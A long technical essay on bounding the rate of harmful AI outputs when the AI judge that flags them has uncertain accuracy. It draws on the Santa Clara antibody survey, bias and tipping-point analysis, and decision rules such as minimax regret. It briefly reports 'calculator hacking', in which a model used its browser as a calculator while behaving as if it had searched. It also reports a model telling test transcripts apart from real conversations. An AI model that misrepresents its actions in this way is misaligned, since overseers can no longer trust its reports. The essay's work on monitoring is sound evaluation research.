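A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false flags in a million outputs, 25 times the 40 that the judge raised. All 40 flags could therefore be false, so the lower limit on the harm rate is zero. To raise that limit above zero with validation data alone, the developer would need to test the judge on at least 75,000 harmless outputs and get no false flags.

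The usual formulas hide this problem. With no false flags in the validation set, they estimate specificity as exactly 1 and set its variance term to zero, as if the developer knew the specificity perfectly. If sensitivity is 0.80, the corrected harm rate is 5 per 100,000. A single false flag among the 3,000 validation outputs would have changed it to minus 37 per 100,000. Small validation sets often contain no errors. In the data of Pugh and colleagues, one antibody test gave the right result on all 222 of its negative samples, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.3%.

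A Bayesian model does not solve the problem either. Flat priors on the harm rate and the false-positive rate make the share of the 40 flags that are real almost equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Forty flags in a million outputs

As with the earlier bounds, the upper limit does not depend on specificity. The developer needs only a minimum sensitivity, a, and an allowance for chance in the number of flags. When flags are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number were above 52, the judge would raise 40 or fewer less than 5% of the time. So if the judge catches at least half of the harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit is

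52 / (1,000,000 × 0.5) ≈ 10 per 100,000

If people review all 40 flags and confirm that 12 of the outputs are harmful, false alarms no longer matter, and the same calculation uses 12 instead of 40. The largest expected number compatible with 12 is about 19.4, so the upper limit falls to 3.9 per 100,000. The review also gives a lower limit. The smallest expected number compatible with 12 is about 6.9, so the harm rate is at least 0.7 per 100,000 even if the judge misses nothing. Reviewing the 40 flagged outputs narrows the range for the harm rate more than labelling tens of thousands of harmless outputs would.

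The reviewers can make mistakes too. If they recognise only 90% of the harmful outputs they see, the judge and reviewers together catch at least 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of harmful outputs, and the limit rises to 4.3 per 100,000. If they wrongly confirm some harmless outputs, the limit is higher than it needs to be, which is safer than a limit that is too low.

### When the judge flags nothing

If the judge flags none of n outputs, the harm rate still has an upper limit. Each output gets a flag with probability at least θ·a, so the probability of no flags at all is at most

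(1 − θ·a)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·θ·a)

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n·θ·a = 3, so the 95% upper limit is

θ ≤ 3/(n·a)

If the judge flags none of n outputs, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the rule of three (3/n) divided by the judge's minimum sensitivity. For a million outputs and a minimum sensitivity of 0.5, the bound is 0.6 per 100,000. The same formula applies if the judge flags some outputs and people find that all the flags are false.

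The next table gives the 95% upper limit per 100,000 outputs for the three results, each from a million outputs:

| Minimum sensitivity | 40 flags, not reviewed | 12 of 40 confirmed | None flagged or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 26 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 104 | 39 | 6.0 |

The absence of flags is reassuring only if the developer has good evidence that the judge would have flagged harms had there been any. The upper limit on the harm rate is higher after no flags with a minimum sensitivity of 0.05 than after 12 confirmed cases with a minimum sensitivity of 0.50.

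These limits also assume that the outputs are independent. If harmful outputs came in batches of ten from the same user, and the judge flagged either all or none of each batch, the limit when the judge flags nothing would be ten times as high.

### Reading the outputs that the judge passed

The developer can have people look for missed harm among the unflagged outputs. Suppose they read 3,000 at random and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the judge may still have missed harm in up to 0.1% of outputs, or about 1,000 in the million. If it caught 12 and missed 1,000, its sensitivity would be about 0.01, so this audit is far too small to support a minimum sensitivity of 0.5. To get a limit of 3.9 per 100,000 without assuming any minimum, people would have to read more than 100,000 unflagged outputs and find no harm.

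The audit can still reveal a large failure by the judge. If the judge overlooked a kind of harm that occurred in one output in 200, the 3,000 audited outputs would contain about 15 examples. Finding even one harmful output would be a good reason to doubt the assumed minimum sensitivity. If sensitivity is at least 0.5 and the harm rate is below 3.9 per 100,000, the judge misses at most about 2 harmful outputs per 100,000, so a sample of 3,000 has at most a 6% chance of containing one.

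A second judge, deliberately set to flag too much, can help people choose which unflagged outputs to review. Suppose it flags 2,000 outputs that the first judge did not, and people find 3 more harmful ones among them, for a total of 15. If the two judges together catch at least 80% of the harmful outputs, the limit falls to 2.9 per 100,000. The developer also learns that the first judge missed at least 3 of the 15. But the 80% is another assumption, and this search cannot find harmful outputs that neither judge flags.

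### Why the minimum sensitivity is hard to establish

The 12 confirmed outputs provide no evidence about the judge's sensitivity, because the developer found them through the judge, which therefore caught all 12. Evidence about sensitivity has to come from harmful outputs found in some other way, such as through user complaints or incident investigations.

Fairly few harmful outputs reported by users are enough to show that the judge's sensitivity is above 0.5. If the judge flags five out of five, or seven out of eight, we can conclude this with 95% confidence. Showing that sensitivity is above 0.9 takes 29 out of 29. However, these calculations treat the reported outputs as a random sample of all real harm. Users probably report the most obvious cases, which may also be the easiest for a judge to recognise.

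The alternative is to invent harmful outputs, by hand or with another language model. Thousands are easy to produce, so the confidence interval can be very narrow, but it describes the judge's sensitivity to invented harm. Invented examples may be easier to catch than real ones if their writers produce what they expect a harmful output to look like. Suppose the judge catches 95% of the invented examples but only 30% of real harmful outputs. The developer would calculate a limit of 2.0 per 100,000 from the 12 confirmed cases, when the correct limit would be 6.5 per 100,000.

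There is some evidence that test cases differ from real ones. Carroll reports that a language model classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from several traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The model seemed to rely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This shows that test cases and real ones are not interchangeable, but not that a judge finds harm easier to recognise in test cases.

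### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Estimates of a true rate can differ widely when the observed positive rate is close to the plausible false positive rate, as in the Santa Clara survey. A Stanford team recruited residents through Facebook in April 2020 and found 50 positives among 3,330 people (1.5%). The test gave 2 false positives among 401 validation samples (0.5%).

After adjusting for sex, ethnicity and postcode, the team reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, which was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected, while estimates from other places ranged from 0.5% to 1%. Gelman and Carpenter point out that the team had not correctly allowed for uncertainty in the test's specificity. A revised version of the study gave an interval of 0.7% to 1.8% before the demographic adjustment.

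Others then reanalysed the data. Gelman reported an interval of 0.3% to 2.4% in a blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020). He and Carpenter later compared a simple Bayesian model with hierarchical ones. Toulis used no prior in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) and found a range of 0% to 2%.

| Analysis | Assumption about the test's accuracy | Prevalence |
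|---|---|---|
| Original study | Uncertainty in specificity not correctly included | 2.5–4.2% |
| Revised study | Same in the survey and in all validation studies | 0.7–1.8% |
| Gelman's blog post | Can vary between laboratories | 0.3–2.4% |
| Simple Bayesian model | Same in the survey and in the first validation data | 0–1.8% |
| Hierarchical model, weak prior | Can vary a lot between studies | 0–16% |
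| Hierarchical model, stronger prior | Varies only a little between studies | 0.1–2.1% |
| Toulis | Constant, at any values the validation data allow | 0–2% |
| Toulis, narrower version | False-positive rate close to 0.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

Only the first row includes the demographic adjustment. The data also differ slightly, since Gelman and Carpenter's simple model uses 103 correct results on 122 known positives and Toulis uses 178 on 197. This has little effect on the prevalence estimate, which depends mostly on specificity here.

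The most important difference is whether the test had the same specificity in the survey as in the validation studies. The revised study pooled 13 of these studies, which had 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. At that rate, about 16 of the survey's 50 positives would be false. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists each study's counts in its code, and these are less reassuring. Seven studies had no false positives in 2,412 samples, while the other six had all 16 in 912 samples. The rate in those six, 1.8%, is higher than the 1.5% of people who tested positive in the survey.

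If the survey's test performed as in those six studies, false positives could account for all 50 positive results. Grouping the studies by their results exaggerates the difference between the groups. But Will Fithian, whose analysis Gelman and Carpenter cite, also rejected a constant specificity, without using priors. Once he allowed specificity to vary, the data were consistent with nobody in the county having been infected.

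Toulis assumed constant error rates, but his range for the prevalence still includes zero because he had too few negative samples. He checked every combination of prevalence, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, and kept those under which the observed counts would not be too improbable. One combination he kept had no infections and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. At that rate, 401 negative samples would give two or fewer false positives about 6% of the time, which is too often to rule the combination out. His method is also cautious when only the prevalence matters, because it keeps a prevalence if any combination of error rates makes it plausible.

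The same validation data were good enough to rule out zero prevalence where infection was more common. In Los Angeles County, 35 of 846 people (4.1%) tested positive, and Toulis's range for prevalence was 1.7% to 5.2%. In New York State, 420 of 3,000 (14%) tested positive, and the range was 12.9% to 16.6% if the test was similar.

The intervals from the Santa Clara re-analyses agree much better at their upper ends than at their lower ends, and most of the upper ends are close to 2%. The exception is the 16% from the hierarchical model with a weak prior. In the three sensitivity studies, the test detected 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 infections, but the weak prior allowed its sensitivity in the survey to be as low as 6.5%. A developer's upper bound on the rate of a rare harm depends in the same way on the minimum sensitivity allowed for the AI judge.

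Neither Toulis nor Gelman and Carpenter believed the true rate was zero. Toulis favoured his narrower range partly because a county of about two million people was very unlikely to have had no infections. That reason relies on outside information, which a developer will not always have for a harm that may never have occurred.

### A production judge that never flagged anything

An AI judge can fail so badly that no correction helps. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's built-in quality check passed all 100 conversations in one generated test batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects, including problems with the customer's cart and with confirming orders.

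If a check catches none of 23 defects, its sensitivity to such defects is at most about 13% by the rule of three. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the true rate when the check flags nothing, because its numerator is then zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing puts no limit on the true rate unless there are independent human data. This is consistent with the bound 3/(n·a), which grows without limit as the minimum sensitivity a approaches zero.

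A developer who had assumed a minimum sensitivity of 0.5 would have calculated that at most 6% of the conversations were defective. In another sample of 80 conversations, two people working separately found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). Defects were common here, but trusting a judge that flags nothing would be the same mistake with a rare harm.

The language model behind the check often detected the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, its notes described a suspected bug in 125, yet all 220 passed because the final verdict did not use the model's notes or quality scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A developer could discover this kind of fault by sending a few blatantly harmful outputs through the whole live system and checking that it flags them. Invented examples are good enough for this test, even if they reveal little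 about sensitivity to real harm.

The test conversations in this study may have been harder than real ones. Zhang and colleagues say their generator produced too many of the situations that the check handled worst, so they expect the check to catch relatively more on ordinary traffic. A developer therefore cannot assume that invented cases always overstate a judge's performance.

### The detection limit in deployment simulation

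In OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic. They made this prediction before looking at how the model had behaved after release, then searched a sample of about 700,000 items from that traffic.

To derive the threshold, Carroll assumes that the search finds any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Carroll allows for up to ten new kinds and a total error probability of 5%, so each kind may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of 20, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. The search found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the prediction.

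The sampling calculation is sound, but the conclusion assumes perfect recall. If the search detected only half the occurrences and still needed ten detections to identify a pattern, the threshold would be 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not detect a certain kind of misbehaviour at all, there would be no threshold for that kind.

The only evidence for the search's recall is that it would have found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Carroll calls this limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour. By the same calculation as for the developer's judge, finding one kind of behaviour out of one is compatible with a recall as low as 5%.

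Another way to estimate the risk from new kinds of harm is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations, as *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) does for defects. If 3 of the developer's 12 confirmed outputs were each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next output shows a new kind of harm would be 3 in a million. This estimate is too high on average, but it is not a 95% limit. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs. The estimate also leaves out any kind of harm that the judge never flags.

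An upper bound calculated from simulated outputs may not hold after release. Calculator hacking occurred in 1.7 per 100,000 simulated replies from GPT-5.4, but in 35.2 per 100,000 in real use. Carroll attributes most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Simulating more replies would have reduced the sampling error, but not the error caused by these differences.

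Sample size becomes the main obstacle for the rarest harms. Carroll notes that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. To show that a harm is at least that rare, a developer would need 30 million conversations with no detected cases if the judge were perfect, and 60 million if it might miss half the harm. Carroll suggests sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. If all the risk lay in a known 1% of traffic, 300,000 conversations from that 1% would be enough with a perfect judge, but the developer would have to be sure that the other 99% was safe.

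## How inaccurate the judge must be to overturn a conclusion

An upper limit on the harm rate depends on a minimum sensitivity for the judge, which the developer often cannot establish. Tipping-point analysis instead starts from a conclusion, such as "the harm rate is below 4%", and finds how inaccurate the judge would have to be for that conclusion to be false. This calculation needs only the flag rate and the threshold in the conclusion (here 4%), so the developer can do it before choosing a prior or any limits on the judge's error rates. The developer can then consider whether the judge could plausibly be that inaccurate.

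### The tipping sensitivity

Let τ be the limit that matters, here 4%. Setting the harm rate in the flag-rate equation equal to τ gives p = τ·Se + (1 − τ)(1 − Sp). Solving for the sensitivity gives

tipping sensitivity = [p − (1 − τ)(1 − Sp)] / τ

If a better-than-chance judge has a sensitivity below this value, the harm rate is above τ. At a harm rate of exactly 4%, 400 of the 10,000 conversations are harmful and 9,600 are harmless, so we can also get the answer by counting:

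| Specificity | False alarms | Real flags among the 300 | Tipping sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 | 300/400 = 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 96 | 204 | 204/400 = 0.51 |
| 0.98 | 192 | 108 | 108/400 = 0.27 |

The judge's measured specificity was 0.99 and its measured sensitivity was 0.80. To overturn the conclusion, sensitivity would have to fall by 29 percentage points on live traffic, to 0.51. A subtler mix of harms lowered live sensitivity to 0.50, slightly below that threshold.

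The conclusion is harder to overturn if the judge has more false positives, because the number of flags is fixed at 300 and more false positives mean fewer real detections. For 400 conversations to be harmful, the judge must then have missed more of them. A developer who overestimates the false-positive rate will therefore think the conclusion is safer than it is. The cautious choice is to assume a specificity of 1, which gives a tipping sensitivity of 300/400, or 0.75. If people have read the flagged conversations and confirmed 200 as harmful, the tipping sensitivity is 200/400, or 0.50, whatever the specificity.

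Sampling error also moves the tipping point. Replacing the 3% flag rate with the upper end of its one-sided 95% interval, about 3.3%, raises the tipping sensitivity from 0.51 to 0.58 at a specificity of 0.99. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated medical example of the same effect. The estimated benefit of a treatment disappeared if patients with missing outcomes were 7.2 points worse than predicted, but the confidence interval already included zero at 4.7 points.

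### The boundary line

The tipping sensitivities form a straight line on a graph with the judge's false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its sensitivity on the vertical axis. For a limit τ of 4%, the line starts at a sensitivity of 0.75 when the false-positive rate is zero. It falls by (1 − τ)/τ, or 24, percentage points for each percentage point increase in the false-positive rate. The harm rate is below 4% above the line.

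The line ends where both rates are 3%. A judge with these rates is no better than chance, and its flags are consistent with any harm rate. The boundary for every limit therefore passes through this point, and changing the limit rotates the line around it.

The graph also shows why the earlier bounds, 1.1% to 5.0%, included harm rates above the limit. The assumed ranges for sensitivity and specificity form a rectangle, and the line cuts off one corner, where sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.75 and specificity is above about 0.994. Most of the rectangle is on the safe side of the line, but the bounds cover the whole rectangle, including that corner.

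### Missing data and bias analysis

Statisticians developed tipping-point analysis for other kinds of uncertainty, such as missing results in clinical trials. When patients drop out, researchers often fill in their results with predictions. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes how analysts of the evoke and evoke+ trials add penalties to the filled-in values to find the point at which a trial's main conclusion would change. According to *Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology*, a conclusion is robust if only a clinically implausible shift would overturn it.

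Researchers can also get a tipping point from a bound. They can fix all the unknown parameters but one, set the bound equal to the value of interest and solve for the remaining parameter, as *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* explains. The developer's upper bound on the harm rate was p/a, where a is the minimum sensitivity. Setting p/a equal to 4% gives a = 0.75, the tipping sensitivity for a judge with no false alarms.

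In epidemiology, the method belongs to quantitative bias analysis, which estimates how far systematic errors could have distorted a result. Greenland (1996) warned in *Basic methods for sensitivity analysis of biases* that random error and measured confounding are sometimes only a fraction of the total error. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) describes a famous early case from 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues examined the claim that a genetic factor caused people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. They showed that such a factor could explain the association between smoking and lung cancer only if its own associations with both were at least as strong, which was implausible given what scientists knew.

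Most bias analyses concern associations like that one, but the same methods work for a simple rate. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* uses them to adjust both prevalence and relative risk when diagnostic codes misclassify patients.

### A boundary or a probability

A boundary shows which combinations of error rates would overturn the conclusion. The developer also needs a prior to calculate the probability that the judge has one of those combinations. The two priors in the earlier Bayesian analysis gave a 7% and a 26% chance of a harm rate above 4%, although the boundary was the same for both. The results differed because the priors gave different weights to the combinations that would overturn the conclusion, all of which have false-positive rates below about 0.6%. The uniform prior put 31% of its weight on such rates, and the logarithmic prior put 78%.

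Greenland (2014), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis*, prefers assigning probabilities to the possible error rates over trying fixed values. He argues that trying fixed values does not explicitly account for how uncertain the rates are. He also argues that the range of values tried is arbitrary, and can be wide enough to include absurd values or narrow enough to leave out real possibilities.

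Probabilities can also account for how unlikely different errors are to be extreme at the same time. Greenland uses the example of a study of antibiotic use in pregnancy and sudden infant death, which found an odds ratio of 1.42 with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.83. He supposes that an unmeasured factor could have multiplied the odds ratio by anything from 0.80 to 1.33. Combining the extremes of that range with the ends of the interval gives an interval from 0.83 to 2.29. Treating 0.80 to 1.33 as a 95% range and combining the two uncertainties as probabilities gives a narrower interval, from 0.96 to 1.97.

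This advantage depends on having a defensible prior. Without one, reporting the boundary is more honest, because readers can compare it with their own beliefs about the judge. For probabilistic analyses, Greenland similarly suggests spreadsheets in which readers enter their own priors.

*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* uses both approaches. Some people in its comparison group may have had stress that no doctor had recorded, so the researchers put a prior on the sensitivity of the medical records, with values from 0.75 to 0.95, and ran 20,000 simulations for each disease. They also calculated how much unrecorded stress would make their results compatible with specific larger effects.

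### OpenAI's figures on mental-health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' messages rather than harmful replies, but a detector's errors affect both kinds of rate in the same way. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls the figures initial estimates and warns that such conversations are difficult to detect and that the numbers may change materially as OpenAI's methods improve. It does not give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether OpenAI corrected the rates for detection errors.

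What would a reader have to believe for the true rate to be twice as high? Suppose that 0.07% is simply the share of users the system flagged, and let v be the share of those flags that are real, known as the precision. The share of all users who are correctly flagged is then p·v, which must equal θ·Se. Dividing gives

θ/p = v/Se

The true rate is therefore double the published one when sensitivity is half the precision. In a million weekly users, the system would have flagged 700:

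| Share of flags that are real | Users correctly flagged | Sensitivity if the true rate is 0.14% | Sensitivity if the true rate is 0.035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 | 0.50 | impossible |
| 75% | 525 | 0.38 | impossible |
| 50% | 350 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 25% | 175 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

For the true rate to be 0.14%, the system must miss half of the affected users if it produces no false positives, and three quarters of them if half its flags are false positives. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall (sensitivity). It compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If that were true of this detector, the published rate could be too high rather than too low. Nothing in the announcement rules out a true rate of twice or half the published one.

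If OpenAI had already corrected the rate, the calculation would be different. Suppose it had counted only confirmed cases and divided by an assumed sensitivity of 0.80. The true rate would then be double the published one if the real sensitivity were 0.40.

It also matters whether accuracy is measured per message or per user, because a system may have several chances to detect the same user. If an affected user sends five worrying messages in a week, and the system catches each one independently, it needs to catch only 13% of such messages to flag half of these users. But false alarms add up in the same way. If ordinary users send 100 messages a week, a false-positive rate of 7 per million messages would flag 0.07% of those users.

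The other percentages in the announcement don't measure the detector's accuracy. Clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time when rating the model's replies. The new model's 92% score on difficult mental-health conversations also measures its replies, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on these tests are not representative of average traffic.

The announcement also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in challenging mental-health conversations by 65% in production traffic. If the method for detecting these replies raised no false alarms and was equally sensitive for both versions, its sensitivity would cancel out of the comparison. Still assuming no false alarms, the update would have made no improvement only if the method were at most 35% as sensitive to the new version's failures as to the old version's. This conclusion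 is harder to overturn than the 0.07% figure, because even a method that misses most failures would not overturn it unless it were much less sensitive to the new version's failures.

### Judging which side is plausible

Other evidence is needed to tell which side of the boundary the judge is on, and sometimes that evidence is clear. For the coffee-ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues calculated the true defect rate implied by a quality check that flagged 10% of conversations. The rate would be 29% to 56% with sensitivities from 0.18 to 0.22, based roughly on human review, and assumed specificities from 0.95 to 1. For it to be below 20%, sensitivity would have to be above 0.50 with a specificity of 1, or above 0.30 with a specificity of 0.95. The estimated sensitivities are well below both values, although they measure the share of recurring kinds of defect that the check caught, not the share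 of defective conversations.

In less clear cases, knowing the tipping point can bias the judgement of which values are plausible. A developer who knows that the conclusion fails below a sensitivity of 0.51 may find reasons to think that 0.55 is the lowest plausible value. Lash and colleagues raise this objection, and *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure* recommends that neither the experts nor the people questioning them know the tipping points in advance. The developer should therefore write down a plausible range for live sensitivity before calculating the tipping point.

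### Changing both error rates at once

Varying one error rate at a time can make a conclusion look much safer than it is. With specificity fixed at 0.99, sensitivity has to fall from 0.80 to 0.51 before the harm rate reaches 4%. With sensitivity fixed at 0.80, no specificity can overturn the conclusion, because the harm rate is only 3.75% even if the judge raises no false alarms. But a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.998 together give a harm rate just above 4%. If we also allow for sampling error in the flag rate, the upper confidence limit reaches 4% at a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.998.

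Sensitivity and the false-positive rate can realistically change together. In the earlier model of a judge that scores each output, a stricter threshold lowers both, and the harm rate would exceed 4% once sensitivity fell to about 0.67 and the false-positive rate to about 0.3%. The developer should therefore plot the whole line and mark the judge's plausible error rates on it, taking into account how they are likely to change together.

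With more sources of error, such as mistakes in the human labels, the boundary becomes a surface in several dimensions and is much harder to interpret. Lash and colleagues think the method may be useful only when there is a single source of bias and the only question is whether that bias could explain the gap between the result and a chosen value. For several biases, they recommend a probabilistic analysis. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* compared joint and separate analyses of the biases in a study of breastfeeding and asthma. The results differed only slightly, but the researchers warn that they may differ more in other studies.

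### Choosing the limit afterwards

A developer can also make a conclusion look robust by raising the limit after seeing the flags:

| Limit τ | Tipping sensitivity, specificity 1 | Tipping sensitivity, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 4% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 6% | 0.50 | 0.34 |

At a specificity of 0.99, the judge would have to miss about two thirds of the harm to overturn the conclusion if the developer chose 6%, but only about one third if the developer chose 3%.

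*Tipping point analysis in network meta-analysis* shows how much the choice of threshold matters in medicine. It re-examined 112 treatment comparisons, varying a correlation assumed in the model. The estimated effect rose by at least 15% for some plausible correlation in 29 comparisons, but by at least 30% in only 20. Someone who wanted the results to look stable could therefore have chosen the 30% threshold.

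Lash, Ahern and colleagues warn in *Bias Analysis Gone Bad* (2021) that researchers unfamiliar with bias analysis may misuse it, in most cases probably unintentionally. The developer can guard against this by recording the limit and the reason for it before running the judge. Publishing the flag rate and the number of conversations also helps, because readers can then calculate the boundary for whatever limit they think is right.

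## Deciding on deployment when the estimate is a range

Recording the limit in advance does not help when the limit falls inside the range. If the judge's live sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.95 and its specificity is between 0.98 and 1, the developer's 300 flags imply a harm rate between 1.1% and 5.0%, a range that includes the 4% limit.

The least controversial rule is to act only when the whole range lies on one side of the limit. If every possible harm rate were below 4%, deploying would dominate holding the system back, meaning that it would be better whatever the true rate. Manski reports a consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option. But here deploying is better at 1.1% and holding is better at 5.0%, so neither option dominates. In that case, Manski adds, nobody can claim that a choice is optimal, only that it is reasonable by some stated criterion.

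### The main rules in the running example

To apply other criteria, the developer needs a scale for the two possible mistakes. Suppose that holding the system back is worth zero, and that deploying it is worth 4 minus the harm rate, in percentage points. Deploying then gains 2.9 points if the harm rate is 1.1% and loses 1.0 point if it is 5.0%:

| Choice | Value at 1.1% | Value at 5.0% | Largest regret |
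|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Deploy to everyone | 2.9 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deploy to 75% of users | 2.2 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

A developer that plans for the worst case picks the row whose lowest value is highest, a rule called maximin. Holding can never be worth less than zero, so the developer holds.

Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the difference between its value and the value of the best option at the true harm rate. Holding has a regret of 2.9 points if the true harm rate is 1.1%, while deploying to everyone has a regret of at most 1.0 point. The developer therefore deploys if the choice is all or nothing.

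The third approach puts a prior on the judge's accuracy and maximises the expected value. With this scale, the decision depends only on the posterior mean harm rate, and the developer deploys if it is below 4%. In the three-judge example, the two analysts found a 42% and a 14% chance that the harm rate exceeds 4%, but their posterior means are 3.2% and 2.1%, so both would deploy. The decision depends on the loss as well as the prior. For example, if the developer deployed only when the chance of exceeding 4% was below 20%, the second analyst would deploy but the first would not.

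*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) credits minimax regret to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951. Abraham Wald's 1950 general theory of decisions based on samples rates a decision rule by its average result over all the samples that could have occurred. In 2000, Manski connected this work with partial identification, where even unlimited data leave a range of possible values. If nobody can credibly assign probabilities to those values, the decision maker faces what economists call ambiguity.

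Wald's approach also shows that little of the developer's problem comes from sampling. Manski proved that, in a choice between two options, the regret of a rule is the probability that it leads to the wrong choice multiplied by the loss from that choice. Suppose the developer knew that the judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, and deployed whenever the corrected rate was below 4%. With 10,000 conversations, the regret would never exceed about 0.04 points, because a wrong choice is likely only when the true rate is close to 4%, and the loss is then small. Not knowing the judge's accuracy raises the largest regret to 1.0 point.

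### Deploying to some of the users

Suppose the developer can give the system to a share s of its users, chosen at random, and that gains and losses are proportional to s. Let L and U be the lower and upper ends of the range and τ the limit. If the true harm rate is U, the regret is s·(U − τ), because the developer should have deployed to nobody. If it is L, the regret is (1 − s)·(τ − L), because the developer should have deployed to everyone. Increasing s raises the regret at U and lowers the regret at L, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

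s·(U − τ) = (1 − s)·(τ − L)

s = (τ − L) / (U − L)

For the developer, s is 2.9/3.9, or about 75%. The largest regret falls from 1.0 point with full deployment to 0.75 points.

This is a version of Manski's formula for dividing a population between a familiar treatment and a new one whose value lies within known limits. He illustrates it with an invented disease that kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, but only one works, and nobody knows which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves all or none, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. He regards both policies as defensible.

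A decision-maker using minimax regret will normally split people between treatments. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports that, when the uncertainty comes from missing data, this rule gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment dominates. Manski finds that a Bayesian whose gains and losses are proportional to the share treated will instead generally treat everyone or no one.

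The 75% figure assumes that the ends of the range are known exactly. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) also accounts for noise in the data. If the identification problem is severe enough, infinitely many rules minimise maximum regret, and all of them sometimes choose the policy at random. The paper suggests using the one that randomises least often. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares regret so that large mistakes count for more. Under that criterion, the best rule always divides the population, however narrow the range.

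### Objections to the rules

The most serious objection concerns the loss. Harm above the limit may be irreversible, or its cost may grow faster than the harm rate. Suppose each point above 4% costs k times as much as each point below it gains. The largest regret from full deployment is then k points, and the divided share becomes 2.9/(2.9 + k):

| k | All or nothing | Share if divided |
|---|---|---|
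| 1 | Deploy | 75% |
| 3 | Hold | 49% |
| 10 | Hold | 23% |
| 30 | Hold | 9% |

Minimax regret can therefore account for severe harms, but the developer has to specify their severity, k, because measuring the judge cannot determine it. The choice changes once k exceeds 2.9. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, Manski (2009) shows that dividing the population remains the minimax-regret solution for a large class of problems in which welfare is not proportional to outcomes.

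Dividing the users helps only if the harm is roughly proportional to the number who get the system. Manski gives carbon emissions as a case where division fails, because emissions anywhere affect the whole planet. An AI system that helps one user carry out an attack can also hurt people who never used it. If full deployment would lead to ten such attacks on average, the chance of at least one is above 99.9%, and it stays above 99.9% if only 75% of users get the system. Where a single attack would be a catastrophe, planning for the worst case is easier to defend.

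As a general policy, though, planning for the worst case can block almost everything. A range from 0.1% to 4.1% would stop a release just as a range from 3.9% to 9% would. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of problems, a maximin decision maker who plans before the data arrive can do no better than to ignore the data. In the developer's case, harm rates above 4% are possible before the judge reads anything. At such a rate, any plan that sometimes leads to deployment has a negative expected value, while always holding is worth zero. Always holding therefore has the best worst case, however many conversations the judge reads. Manski adds in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that deferring to the status quo can prevent people from learning whether an innovation is better.

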